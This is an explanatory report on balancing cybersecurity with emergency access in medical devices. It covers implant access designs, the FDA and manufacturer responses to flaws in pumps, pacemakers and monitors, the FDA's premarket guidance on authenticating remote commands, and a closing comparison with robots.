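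| Visible password tattoo | 1 / 6 | Not shown |

The tattoos were technically reasonable, but patients and providers objected to them. One Jewish patient immediately thought of concentration camps. Providers worried that blood or an injury could hide the tattoo, that an ultraviolet lamp might not be at hand, and that the password would be hard to change. Patients disliked the bracelet partly because it made their condition visible to others, and one compared it to the Scarlet Letter.

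Some patients objected that an implant that unlocked itself in an emergency would change its security without telling them. The providers doubted that it would recognize an emergency, since existing implants misread some heart rhythms. It would also stay locked to a new cardiologist when a patient had simply moved.

The guard wristband was the favorite in both studies. AlTawy and Youssef say providers liked it because it guarantees access in an emergency. Providers did praise this, but the wristband they saw also warned of strong magnets and called an ambulance. The patients saw a plain version as well, which none of the 11 liked and four disliked. So at least for patients, the extra features seem to have mattered more than the security.

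Ten of 12 patients said they were not concerned that someone might change their implant's settings without permission, although seven of nine thought future implants should have protection. This lack of concern is a serious problem for a wristband that protects only people who wear it and keep it charged. A patient who isn't worried may well not wear it, which leaves the implant open to everyone.

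These samples are far too small to rank designs that had similar results. The touching programmer seems the best compromise, because no patient disliked it and patients don't have to do anything for it in daily life. The providers' reasons are more useful than their votes. They wanted simple access ("Please, please, please keep it SIMPLE," one wrote) that did not depend on a network, extra equipment or a cooperative patient.

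### Can one design be secure, fast and accountable?

James, Schmitt and colleagues reviewed this work in *Balancing Security and Safety* (2026) and concluded that no single mechanism can be best at everything. They compare designs on three measures:

- **Security** is how well the design resists unauthorized access.
- **Responsiveness** depends on how long a clinician needs to intervene successfully.
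- **Accountability** is how clearly a later investigator can tell who did what.

Using the magnet is usually fast, but anyone can do it, and even when the implant records that a magnet was present, it cannot record who held it. IMDfence with smart cards provides much better security and accountability, but gives a paramedic more to do.

James and colleagues add that the choice of design affects who bears the remaining risk. Patients bear it when anyone nearby can gain access, because they must trust everyone near them, while emergency codes shift it to clinicians, who may have to answer for using them. James and colleagues argue that in an emergency, a locked-out doctor may be a greater danger than an attacker.

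As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 patients a year need emergency access to their implants, and that the required credential is missing in 2% of cases. Doctors are then locked out 200 times a year. If a lockout and an attack do equal harm on average, the credential is worth requiring only if it prevents more than 200 attacks a year. A lock that opens for doctors 98% of the time can therefore still do more harm than good. The balance could change suddenly, though, because a published attack might work on thousands of patients, while each lockout affects only one.

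The review's general claim is plausible, and none of the designs described here contradicts it. But James and colleagues relied on their interpretation of selected earlier papers and ran no experiment. They borrowed evidence about stress and errors from other areas of medicine, and they describe their claims about emergency work as theoretical deductions. They say that stronger security slows the clinician down beyond some threshold, and they draw this tradeoff as a curve, but they measured no access times and do not say where the threshold lies.

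The claim is also consistent with security gains that add little or no delay. IMDfence's encryption added 14 ms. An implant that required contact with a programmer before accepting long-range commands would be much safer than the defibrillator of 2008 and perhaps no slower to use. The serious delays occur when a clinician has to find, remember or reach something, and a designer can try to remove those steps without weakening the encryption. Consistent with this, James and colleagues want regulators to set a maximum time for emergency access, require a record of every override, and have makers test their designs with clinicians under stress.

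### What reached patients

Most heart implants have the magnet response. Proximity is also used to some extent, since the providers' study describes the touching programmer as the design closest to existing practice. Some newer implants connect to the patient's phone by Bluetooth, with extra protections that the makers keep secret. By 2020 the leading makers said they had fixed the weaknesses researchers had found, in some cases with software updates.

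The tattoos, the Cloaker, the Shield, the pulse keys and IMDfence appear to have remained research proposals. An implant's battery lasts 5 to 15 years, so hospitals would have to handle both old and new designs for years. A new design also needs regulatory approval, and emergency staff everywhere would have to learn it and carry any equipment it requires.

The makers would also have to cooperate. A paramedic rarely knows which company made a patient's implant, and an ambulance cannot carry every company's programming device. Siddiqi and colleagues concluded in 2020 that commercial implants had no true emergency access, and that creating it would require a common standard. Without one, an ambulance crew treating a patient with an unfamiliar defibrillator can probably do no more than suspend its shocks with a magnet.

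## What did regulators do when remote access to medical devices proved insecure?

Most of these protective designs stayed in the laboratory, while patients and hospitals kept using devices with weaker protection. Between 2015 and 2025, device makers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, responded in four ways when researchers found flaws in these devices. They advised people to keep using the device, repaired its software, switched off its remote function or withdrew it. Any of these responses could harm patients, because they often could not do without the vulnerable device.

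### An infusion pump near the end of its life

Hospira's Symbiq pump delivered fluids and drugs to hospital patients and exchanged data with the hospital's computers over a network. Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that an intruder on that network could control the pump and change the dose. On July 31, 2015, the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps (*Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System*). The American Hospital Association (2015) reported that the FDA knew of no harm to patients and no intrusion at any hospital. There seems to be no public count of the pumps in use.

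Withdrawal was a drastic response to a flaw that nobody was known to have exploited, and Hospira was already offering an update that blocked some of the remote access. But it caused hospitals relatively little disruption. Hospira had announced in May 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq for business reasons, according to *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses* in the trade magazine MD+DI. A nurse can also move a patient from one pump to another in minutes. Until the new pumps arrived, hospitals could disconnect the old ones from the network and update their drug settings by hand.

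### Updating a pacemaker inside a patient

Doctors cannot easily replace an implanted pacemaker. St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators communicate by radio with Merlin@home, a monitor in the patient's home that sends readings to the clinic. In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could reach the implants through this monitor. In January 2017, the FDA confirmed that someone could alter a monitor to send commands that would drain an implant's battery or make it deliver the wrong pacing or shocks.

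Abbott, which had just bought St. Jude, sent the monitors a software patch over the network. Qian, Channels and colleagues report in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* that it reached nearly all monitors in active use. The patch made the monitors harder to misuse, but the implants still accepted commands from unauthorized equipment.

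In August 2017, the FDA approved new firmware, or built-in software, for Abbott pacemakers that requires authorization from any device trying to connect. CISA noted in *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* that an outside security firm had checked that the firmware worked. Mezher (2017) listed six affected models in *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*. The update was legally a recall, but the FDA advised doctors against precautionary removal of the pacemakers.

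The monitors had received their patch at home, but each pacemaker patient had to visit a clinic. A clinician holds a wand over the implant for about three minutes while the programmer loads the new firmware. During that time the pacemaker runs in a basic backup mode, pacing at 67 beats a minute regardless of the doctor's earlier settings. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) explains that a defibrillator in this mode cannot deliver shocks, so the update isn't available on the programmer when a patient's heart is racing. The FDA advised that patients who depend on pacing get the update at a clinic with temporary pacing at hand (Fornell, 2017, *Abbott, St. Jude Medical Fixes Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of its Pacemakers, ICDs*).

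The FDA also published the failure rates it expected, which CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reprints. The last column of the table shows how many failures those rates would produce across all 465,000 pacemakers.

| Problem | Expected rate | Expected number of pacemakers |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
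| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

In April 2018, Abbott extended the update to 11 families of defibrillators (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*). Doctors could turn off the radio in defibrillators that could not accept the update.

By November 2019, doctors had carried out about 406,000 updates worldwide. Abbott counted complications in 0.032% of them, or roughly 130. Most of these patients felt discomfort from the backup pacing, and a smaller number became dizzy or short of breath. About 16 needed another operation. These figures come from Abbott, which wanted more doctors to install the update, and may leave out unreported problems.

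In a similar count published in 2020 and summarized by Qian and colleagues, Saxon and colleagues reported that nine of 220,500 pacemakers and eight of 196,800 defibrillators became stuck in backup mode and had to be removed. That is about one in 24,500 for either kind of implant, close to the rate of complete failure the FDA had predicted.

### Why three quarters of the implants went without the update

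Despite these low rates, doctors had updated only 24% of the active implants. Patients who depended on their pacemakers were less likely to have received the update. Saxon and colleagues thought waiting was justifiable because nobody had reported an attack on any of the devices in the FDA's notices.

At a rate of one failure in 24,500 updates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would lead to about 19 replacements. If an attack did as much harm as a replacement operation, the update would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least 19 attacks over the life of the implants. If an attack did ten times as much harm, preventing two would be enough. Doctors could look up the risk of a failed update but had to guess the risk of an attack, and the absence of recorded attacks does not mean that none will happen after someone publishes a working method.

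A patient whose heart barely beats without the pacemaker has the most to lose from a failed update, but also from an attack, so dependence on pacing doesn't clearly favor delaying the update.

*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* presents the update as a success because the alternative was much worse. Patients would have had to wait for the company to build replacements and for doctors to implant them. That is a good argument for making implants updatable, but it is less persuasive to a patient who feels well and has never heard of anyone being attacked.

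### A defense that probably shocked a patient

Qian and colleagues later described a harm that occurred without an attacker. A 56-year-old woman was sitting on her couch when her St. Jude defibrillator gave her a painful shock. It shocked her again two hours later. She had regular checkups and a home monitor, but nobody had installed the new firmware in her implant.

Her monitor had connected and disconnected several times in a short time. The old firmware was programmed to treat this pattern as a possible attack and switch the defibrillator to backup mode. In that mode it responds to any heart rate above 146 beats a minute as if it were a deadly rhythm, but her doctors had set the limits at 160 and 214. She was known to have atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that is seldom immediately fatal, and a month earlier it had kept her heart rate above 150 for hours. Atrial fibrillation most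 likely caused the shocks, but the doctors couldn't confirm this because the defibrillator stores no heart recordings in backup mode.

Of about 83,000 similar defibrillators with home monitoring, about 250 (0.30%) had reset themselves in this way, and none of those 250 had the new firmware. The patch for the home monitors had made these resets more likely, so updating only the monitors left some patients with a new risk. In early 2022, almost three quarters of the affected defibrillators still had the monitor patch without the new firmware, according to the journal publisher's press release, *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022).

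This gave doctors a second measured risk to compare with the risk of updating. Resets were about 70 times as common as defibrillators ruined by the update, though a clinician can reverse a reset in a few minutes and most resets probably cause no shock. One of the paper's authors worked for Abbott, which had an interest in the result, but the comparison is still a strong reason to update these defibrillators. It provides little evidence about the pacemakers, which do not deliver shocks.

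The new firmware also responds better to a suspected attack. It tolerates more dropped connections, and if it still detects a possible attack, it turns off the radio until a clinician examines the implant. The patient temporarily loses remote monitoring but keeps the treatment the doctor chose.

### Two choices at Medtronic

Medtronic used to send new software over the internet to the CareLink programmers in clinics. Researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts helped show that an attacker could load other software onto these devices instead. Medtronic's *Security bulletins* recounts that the company published its first bulletin on the problem in February 2018, but found only in a further review with the FDA that an attacker could exploit some of the flaws remotely.

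The programmers connected through a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel across the internet. According to SecurityWeek, they did not check that the tunnel was still open before downloading. Davis reported in *Medical device vendor disables internet updates over hacking risk, FDA alerts* that about 34,000 programmers were affected. An altered programmer could change the treatment of every patient whose implant it adjusted.

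In October 2018, with the FDA's approval, Medtronic blocked the programmers from its update network. Its staff would instead bring new software to clinics on a secured USB drive. Medtronic had no reports of an attack or of harm to a patient. Patients lost almost nothing because clinics could still use the programmers to adjust implants, but visiting thousands of clinics would take time and delay the repair of any other flaw. In a letter to customers, Medtronic (2020) called the shutdown temporary and announced a security improvement related to the network.

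Five months after the shutdown, the FDA made a very different choice about Conexus, the radio link between Medtronic's defibrillators and their programmers and home monitors. Conexus lets doctors follow patients at home and adjust their implants. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reports that the link had no encryption, authentication or authorization. Someone within radio range could therefore intercept or alter its messages. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of thousands. Halperin and colleagues had attacked a defibrillator by radio in the laboratory eleven years before the FDA's decision.

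The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices, Programmers, and Home Monitors* (2019) advised patients and doctors to keep using the devices as intended. It advised them to use only monitors from a clinic or Medtronic, and advised clinics to keep the programmers on well-managed networks. Medtronic (2019) credited outside researchers with finding the flaws and later added software updates for some models to its bulletin.

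### Insulin pumps that no update could fix

Three months later, the FDA told users of some Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps to replace them. These wearable pumps communicate by radio with other equipment, such as a blood glucose meter. A nearby attacker could change the settings to deliver too much insulin, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar, or to stop the insulin, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a harmful buildup of acids in the blood.

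Menon reports that Medtronic recalled 11 insulin pump models because no update could fix them. Until a replacement arrived, patients were to keep the pump and its accessories under their control, keep its serial number private and watch for unexpected alarms or changes in blood sugar. The FDA again knew of no injuries. Patients can change pumps without an operation, so the recall did not carry the risk of replacing a defibrillator.

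The newer MiniMed 600 series had a weakness that an attacker could exploit only from nearby, while the user was pairing the pump with another component. In September 2022, the FDA issued a warning and Medtronic told users what precautions to take, but this time patients could keep their pumps. An attack could still cause a wrong dose of insulin, as in 2019, but attackers had far fewer opportunities.

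### Did Contec's patient monitors contain a backdoor?

The most disputed case concerns the CMS8000, a bedside monitor from the Chinese company Contec. It displays a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, oxygen level and other vital signs, and can send them over a network so a nurse can follow several patients from one place. Other companies sell it under their own names, which makes it harder for a hospital to know whether it has one. The FDA's notice, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), does not include the number of affected monitors.

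In late 2024, CISA researchers were checking Contec's fix for another flaw when they found that the company's patient monitor could contact a fixed internet address belonging to a university, copy files from it and run them. Anyone who controlled that address could potentially take over the monitor. In a test with an invented patient on a simulated network, the monitor also began sending patient data to the address as soon as it started up.

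CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) concludes that the backdoor was very unlikely to be just a badly made update function. The monitor did not check whether new files were genuine and kept no record of their versions. It also overwrote its existing files, so a hospital could not know what software it was running. Contec's revised software from December 2024 still contained the backdoor.

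Researchers at the security company Claroty took a monitor apart and found the same function, but explained it differently. In *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, they report that Contec's manual lists the address and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central server. In a hospital that did so, the monitor would connect to a computer in the building. But Contec had chosen a public internet address instead of one reserved for private networks, so in a hospital with a different setup the monitor would try to reach its server over the internet. Claroty could start the software update only by pressing a button on the monitor during startup, and it found no update server at the university's address.

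Claroty therefore judged that the monitor most likely had an insecure design rather than a hidden backdoor. The manual is good evidence for this, because a company planning to take over monitors secretly would be unlikely to publish the address. CISA's three reasons show that the update function was dangerous, but careless engineers could have built it that way.

CISA kept its finding when it revised its advisory, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, in February 2025. It credited Claroty with finding a second way to trigger the connection and listed that as "hidden functionality" too. It also noted that the function bypassed the monitor's network settings and that the first method could turn a disabled network connection back on. The printed address does not justify letting the monitor override a hospital's decision to keep it offline.

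The FDA defines a backdoor as hidden functionality that users are not told about and that can let unauthorized people bypass security controls. Whether the monitor fits that definition depends on whether telling users the address counts as telling them what the monitor would do with it. Under a broader definition that includes access built in for convenience, the monitor had a backdoor even if Claroty is right about Contec's intentions.

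Intent matters less to a hospital than to investigators deciding whether they face a deliberate campaign to collect patient data, because an attacker could exploit the function either way. In 2022, Claroty showed how an intruder could display false vital signs on the monitor or disable it until someone paid a ransom.

The FDA told anyone who relied on the remote features of Contec's patient monitor to unplug it and find an alternative. Others could keep using it at the bedside with its network connections off. Contec's patch, announced in July 2025, removes all networking functions. The monitor still works, but a nurse has to be with the patient to read it. The FDA knew of no injuries or attacks.

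### What decided between the four options

In *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA recommends that makers assess how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly this could hurt a patient. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the maker should reduce it. This formal test helps to decide whether to act, but the choice of remedy seems to have depended more on what patients would lose.

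| Case | Without the remote function | Without the device | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiq pumps, 2015 | Staff update drug settings by hand | The hospital uses another pump | Withdraw |
| Abbott pacemakers, 2017 | No home monitoring | Surgery | Patch in a clinic |
| Medtronic programmers, 2018 | Updates arrive by USB | Clinics cannot adjust implants | Switch off internet updates |
| Medtronic radio link, 2019 | No home monitoring | Surgery | Keep using, patch some later |
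| MiniMed pumps, 2019 | No link to other equipment | The patient uses another pump | Withdraw |
| Contec monitors, 2025 | Staff read the screen at the bedside | The hospital uses another monitor | Switch off networking |

The FDA and the manufacturers generally chose the remedy that cut off the attacker's access with the least burden on patients. They switched off a remote function when the device was still useful without it, and withdrew a device when patients could easily get another. When removing an implant would require surgery, they left it in place and repaired it if they could.

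The Medtronic radio link fits this rule worst, because it had no authentication yet drew the mildest response. Patients could have unplugged their home monitors and visited the clinic more often, much as hospitals disconnected their Contec monitors. But they would have lost their remote checks, and the implant's radio link would have stayed open. Doctors could also have turned off the radio in implants that allowed it, as they could with some older Abbott defibrillators.

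The FDA's choice therefore makes sense only if remote monitoring prevents more harm than attackers are likely to cause. This is plausible, since remote monitoring helps doctors notice failing batteries and dangerous heart rhythms early, while an attacker would have to be near a particular patient. But the choice rests on a judgment about future attacks that nobody could test. The rule also sets no limit on how long a known flaw may remain unfixed, which matters for a device that stays in a patient for a decade.

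### Has an attack on a medical device hurt anyone?

As of September 2026, the Contec warning was still the latest notice on the FDA's public *Cybersecurity* list. The agency knew of no injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents in the listed cases. It also knew of no one who had deliberately targeted a device in clinical use.

Menon counted 18 notices between June 2013 and January 2025, four of them before 2018 and 14 since, and classed all but one as high severity. Menon reads the increase as a sign of a growing threat, but it may also mean that more researchers were looking and more devices had radios. Menon assigned the severity ratings without a formal scoring system. The notices describe flaws, not attacks on patients, although Menon's title refers to "breaches".

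The FDA's statement also covers only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Contec's monitor kept no record of the files it replaced, and the defibrillator that shocked the woman on her couch stored no recording of her heartbeat. A doctor investigating an unexplained shock or overdose may therefore have little evidence. An attack on many patients would be much harder to miss, so the lack of reported attacks is better evidence against large attacks than against a single concealed one.

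Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among health organizations, told HealthTech (2026) that ransomware attacks on hospitals had affected patient safety by making devices and their data unavailable. The attackers did not need to take control of a pacemaker or change a pump's dose.

Ordinary faults in implants have also caused far more documented harm than attacks on them. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* describes a problem in Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers linked to more than 800 injuries and two deaths. Battery trouble could make these pacemakers reset repeatedly and enter Safety Mode, a fallback for critical failures. Surgeons then had to replace them. Safety Mode, like the defibrillator's backup mode, was meant to protect patients but became a hazard to them.

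## Which designs for remote commands does the FDA accept?

Recalls and patches deal with devices that patients already use. The FDA can also act earlier, because many makers must apply to it before selling a device. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains to these makers what reviewers look for, including how a device should handle commands from outside. It doesn't list approved designs, because reviewers judge each device as a whole.

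### What binds a maker and what doesn't

The guidance, which the FDA issued on February 3, 2026, uses "should" for recommendations, not legal requirements. A maker may use another method that satisfies the law. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that the FDA mandates no specific technical measures.

Section 524B of the US law on medical devices does bind makers. Congress added it in December 2022, and it has applied since March 29, 2023. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that applies to sell such a device must:

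- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- make patches available, on a regular cycle for known flaws that are unacceptable and as soon as possible for critical ones
- list the software components in the device.

The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. It includes devices with a Bluetooth radio, a USB port that only service staff use, or the magnetic coil through which an older type of implant communicates with a programming device a few centimeters away. But the duties apply to new applications, so a device already on sale in March 2023 comes under them only if its maker applies to change it.

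Section 524B does not specify any technique, not even encryption. The FDA's recommendations matter mainly because its reviewers can reject a device. Many devices reach the market after their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In one of the FDA's examples, the alarm software for a central nursing station lacks the encryption it needs to protect against a recently identified threat. Reviewers might ask for more test data, and if the data were inadequate, they would probably rule that the software was not substantially equivalent. A maker can therefore leave out a recommended control only if it shows that something else provides the same protection.

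The first version of the FDA's guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014), had less than two pages of controls for device makers to consider. The agency issued new versions in September 2023 and in June 2025, when it added advice on section 524B. The 2026 revision mainly aligns the text with new rules on quality management.

### Commands that someone forges or copies

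The FDA advises device makers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. Most of its advice on remote commands follows from this assumption.

The FDA recommends strong cryptographic authentication to stop forged or altered commands. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the command, and the code no longer matches if anyone changes the command on the way. The device itself, such as a pump, should check the code. If a hospital server did the checking, an attacker who bypassed the server could send commands directly to the pump.

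The FDA also tells device makers not to rely on checksums for security, as the brake link on American freight trains does. It considers secret handshakes without cryptography weak too, because anyone who works out the sequence can imitate it. Readings need the same protection as commands, because a false glucose reading could make an automated insulin pump deliver the wrong dose even if nobody forged a command.

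Some patients already have a control of this kind, in the new firmware that the FDA approved for Abbott's pacemakers.

A copied command is harder to detect, because it was genuine the first time. An attacker could record a clinician's command to suspend treatment and send it again a week later, without knowing the key. One remedy the FDA suggests is a nonce, a number that the two sides use only once. A typical exchange works like this:

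1. The programmer asks to send a command, and the implant replies with a random number.
2. The programmer computes a code from the command, the number and the secret key, and sends the code with the command.
3. The implant repeats the calculation. If the codes match, it carries out the command and discards the number.

A recording of the second step is useless later, because the implant will have generated a different number. But the range of possible numbers has to be large. With 16 binary digits there are only 65,536 possibilities, and an attacker who could start ten exchanges a second would wait about two hours, on average, for the recorded number to come up again. With 128 binary digits, the average wait would be about 10³⁰ years.

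### Keys that open only one device

Authentication depends on keeping the key secret. Attackers can buy a device and take it apart, so the FDA recommends a design in which fully compromising one device reveals no keys for any other. This rules out storing a master key on each device or calculating a device's key from its serial number, which patients may give out when they ask for information or check whether a recall affects them.

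Public-key cryptography can prevent an attacker who takes one device apart from forging commands to others. Each device stores a public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, while the maker or the hospital keeps the private key that creates signatures. An attacker who breaks into the place where the private key is kept could still forge commands, so the FDA also wants makers to describe how they create, store and transfer every key and password, including those on their own servers.

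Three other controls are simpler. Each can also get in a clinician's way, a cost that the FDA mostly leaves makers to work out.

| Recommendation | Attack it answers | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions expire, and the device and an outside server check each other again at every new session | Someone takes over a connection that a clinician left open | A clinician has to log in again during a procedure |
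| Least privilege: each user has only the powers that the task requires | A thief with a patient's login tries to change the dose | A nurse lacks a power that the patient suddenly needs |
| Refusal by default: the device rejects whatever its maker has not expressly permitted | Someone connects through a port or radio that the maker overlooked | The device turns away another hospital's equipment |

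### Proof that a person is there

If an attacker steals a key or takes over a clinic's programming device, the attacker's commands will pass every cryptographic check. For operations where a false command could cause harm, the FDA therefore recommends "additional, non-routine signals of intent based on physical actions". Its example is a momentary switch, which works only while someone presses it. A remote attacker cannot press the switch, even with a valid command.

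The signal should be non-routine, presumably because people who have to confirm everything soon do it without thinking. The spring in the switch is also useful because nobody can leave the switch in the wrong position by mistake, as staff at the Saudi plant did with the key switch that should have stopped Triton.

The FDA does not specify where the switch should be or how to wire it, and the protection depends on both. If the switch is on the programmer and only signals the programmer's software, malware can fake a press. Putting the switch on the device that receives the command avoids this, at least for a pump or monitor at the bedside.

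Even then, pressing the switch proves only that someone wanted to do something. Unless the pump displays the dose it is about to set, a nurse might press the switch to approve a small increase while an infected computer sends a large one. The FDA allows a press to authorize either one command or a whole session. Approving one command at a time gives malware less to exploit but requires more presses.

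Another of the FDA's examples would suit implants better, because nobody can press a switch under the skin. A programmer could gain greater powers by sending a signal through near-field communication, the very short-range radio that contactless payment cards use. A home monitor across the room, which uses ordinary radio, cannot produce that signal. An implant could then let the monitor read its battery level but accept changes to treatment only from a programmer close to the patient's chest.

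A near-field signal indicates that the equipment is close but doesn't identify who is holding it. The FDA prefers cryptographic checks, but it accepts other "compelling evidence" for granting privileges if the maker provides a benefit-risk assessment and security tests. The tests matter because the design relies on an assumption about the physical limits of distant equipment. The same kind of assumption failed for the scheme that measured distance by sound, and a large antenna can somewhat extend the range of a near-field signal.

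### When every monitor restarts at once

A maker applying to sell a device should also submit several "views", which are diagrams with explanations of how data and commands move through the whole system. In the multi-patient harm view, the maker explains how its devices would resist or respond to an attack that could hurt many patients.

The FDA's example is a hospital where all the bedside monitors on a network restart at the same time. While they restart, none is tracking vital signs, and there are too few staff to watch every patient in person.

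**A simplified example.** Suppose a ward has 30 monitors, and each one restarts for two minutes at a random moment once every 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. There are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of monitors, so the chance that at least two are down at any given moment is roughly

435 × (2 / 43,200)² ≈ 0.0000009,

or about one in a million. A nurse can nearly always stand beside the one patient whose monitor is down. If an attacker makes all 30 restart together once a month, the ward loses the same total amount of monitoring, 60 minutes across all patients. But five nurses would then have to watch 30 patients, any of whom might be in cardiac arrest. A maker that counted only how often each monitor fails would see no difference between the two cases.

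Giving each monitor its own key makes such an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because one server may send commands or updates to all the monitors. The view therefore has to include the device, the maker's servers and the hospital's network.

According to the consultancy Innolitics, an earlier draft of the FDA's guidance put a connected device in the higher of two risk tiers only if an incident could directly harm multiple patients. The 2026 guidance instead recommends the multi-patient view even for simple devices, although a single diagram will probably be enough for a device whose only connection is a USB port.

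### Working offline, keeping records and installing updates

An attacker who cannot forge a command may still be able to block one. The FDA recommends that devices withstand network outages and floods of traffic, and that makers specify how well each part of the system can work when it loses contact with the rest, including for a long time. It leaves the maker to decide what the device should do while it is cut off. Many treatments should continue, as when a pacemaker's home monitor loses its connection and the pacemaker keeps pacing.

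A device can also do harm by overreacting to a suspected attack, as the defibrillator that shocked a woman on her couch probably did. The FDA advises makers to weigh the benefits and risks before they let a security alert change how a device works.

Makers should consider how a device responds to failed logins. Blocking all access after several wrong passwords stops an attacker from guessing, but it also lets the attacker lock out the doctor by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

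The FDA recommends recording events such as login attempts, changes to settings and unusual network traffic, and storing the records securely outside the device, so that investigators have evidence if an attack succeeds. These records might show whether a command or a fault caused an overdose. An authorized user should also be able to restore trusted default settings, and the device's critical functions should keep working even if an attacker has taken over part of it.

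Updates need particularly strict checks. The FDA recommends that devices install only software with valid cryptographic authentication, such as a digital signature, and that the authentication also cover the version number. If it doesn't, an attacker could install an old but genuine version and bring back a flaw the maker had already fixed. If a hospital has to return to an older version for safety reasons, the maker can sign a special authorization, and the device should log the change.

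The design should also protect an update along its whole path. The FDA's example is software that travels from a maker's server to the programmer in a heart clinic, partly over equipment that the maker doesn't control. Medtronic's old update network failed to protect the whole path.

The FDA also asks makers to track what share of known flaws they have patched, how long each patch takes to produce, and how long it then takes to reach the devices in use. The last figure may be the most revealing, given how many of Abbott's heart implants went without their update. Section 524B requires makers to offer patches but does not require anyone to install them.

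### How does a doctor without credentials get in?

In its 2014 guidance, the FDA wrote that security controls "should not unreasonably hinder access" to a device intended for use in an emergency. The 2026 version has no passage on emergency access and no explanation for the change.

Makers still have to address the problem. Availability is one of the FDA's five security objectives, and makers should check that their security controls don't create safety risks. A proper check has to consider an unconscious patient whose doctor lacks the password.

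But the FDA's method makes the two risks hard to compare. A maker can estimate how often doctors will be without a credential. The FDA holds that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack from past data or modeling, so it tells makers to assess how easily someone could exploit a flaw. That is sensible because attackers don't strike at random, but it gives a maker no way to decide whether closing a flaw that is "easy to exploit" justifies 200 lockouts a year.

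Some of the recommended controls also make emergency access harder. If every implant has its own key, a programming device at an unfamiliar hospital will not have the right one, and an implant that denies connections by default will block that device.

Other organizations explicitly mention emergency access. AdvaMed, an association of American device makers, tells manufacturers in its *Medical Device Cybersecurity Foundational Principles* (2023) to ensure that security measures don't degrade a device's intended use, including emergency access. IMDRF, an international forum of regulators, includes emergency access among the features that makers should consider in its *Principles and Practices for Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2020). The FDA says its own guidance is generally in line with the IMDRF document.

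European regulators go further than the FDA. MDCG's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), from a group that represents the EU's member states, warns that security can harm patients if it is too restrictive or too weak. For instance, a screen that goes blank to protect private data is dangerous if a surgeon needs it to see the patient's vital signs. In an emergency, medical staff "must be able to access an implanted cardiac device without restrictions", while strong security applies the rest of the time.

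That goal is clearer than anything in the FDA's text, but the MDCG does not explain how an implant could distinguish an emergency from an attack. Taken literally, access without restrictions would again let in the attacker who bought a programmer on eBay. The European guidance isn't binding either, and it was last revised in July 2020. *Letter on cybersecurity* (2026), from Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, suggests that the guidance would benefit from an update.

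A maker could try to build emergency access from controls that the FDA already recommends. The implant might accept a few emergency commands, such as suspending shocks or starting fixed-rate pacing, from any compatible programmer held against the skin. It would refuse all other commands and record each use. The near-field example comes close to this, but the FDA offers it as a way to give a programmer more control over the implant, not to give access to a doctor without credentials. The maker would have to convince reviewers that the emergency commands were enough to help a surgeon but of little use to an attacker. An ambulance crew would still need a compatible programmer.

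## How far do the medical designs carry over to robots?

Emergency access to an implant is hard to design partly because a doctor may need it for several things, such as suspending shocks, starting fixed-rate pacing or changing the treatment. In an emergency with a robot, the person on the scene nearly always just wants the robot to stop. A robot maker can therefore meet the need with much narrower emergency access. The table compares implants and robots in other respects.

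| | Heart implant | Robot or vehicle | For robots, the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a stop | Can kill a patient who depends on pacing | Usually lost work, but dangerous for a car in traffic, a drone in the air or a walking humanoid | Mostly helps |
| Harm from no stop | One patient gets the wrong treatment | The machine may injure several people, including bystanders | Hurts |
| Who is nearby | Always the patient, often no clinician | Trained workers, the general public or nobody | Helps in a factory, hurts elsewhere |
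| Power and computing | One battery for 5 to 15 years and a small chip | A rechargeable battery and often a full computer | Helps |
| Replacement | Surgery | Staff switch the robot off and use another | Helps |
| Machines on one server | Many home monitors, but changes to treatment normally need a programmer nearby | Up to hundreds of thousands, which may all take commands from it | Hurts |
| Review before sale | A regulator examines the design | Often none, depending on the machine and the country | Hurts |

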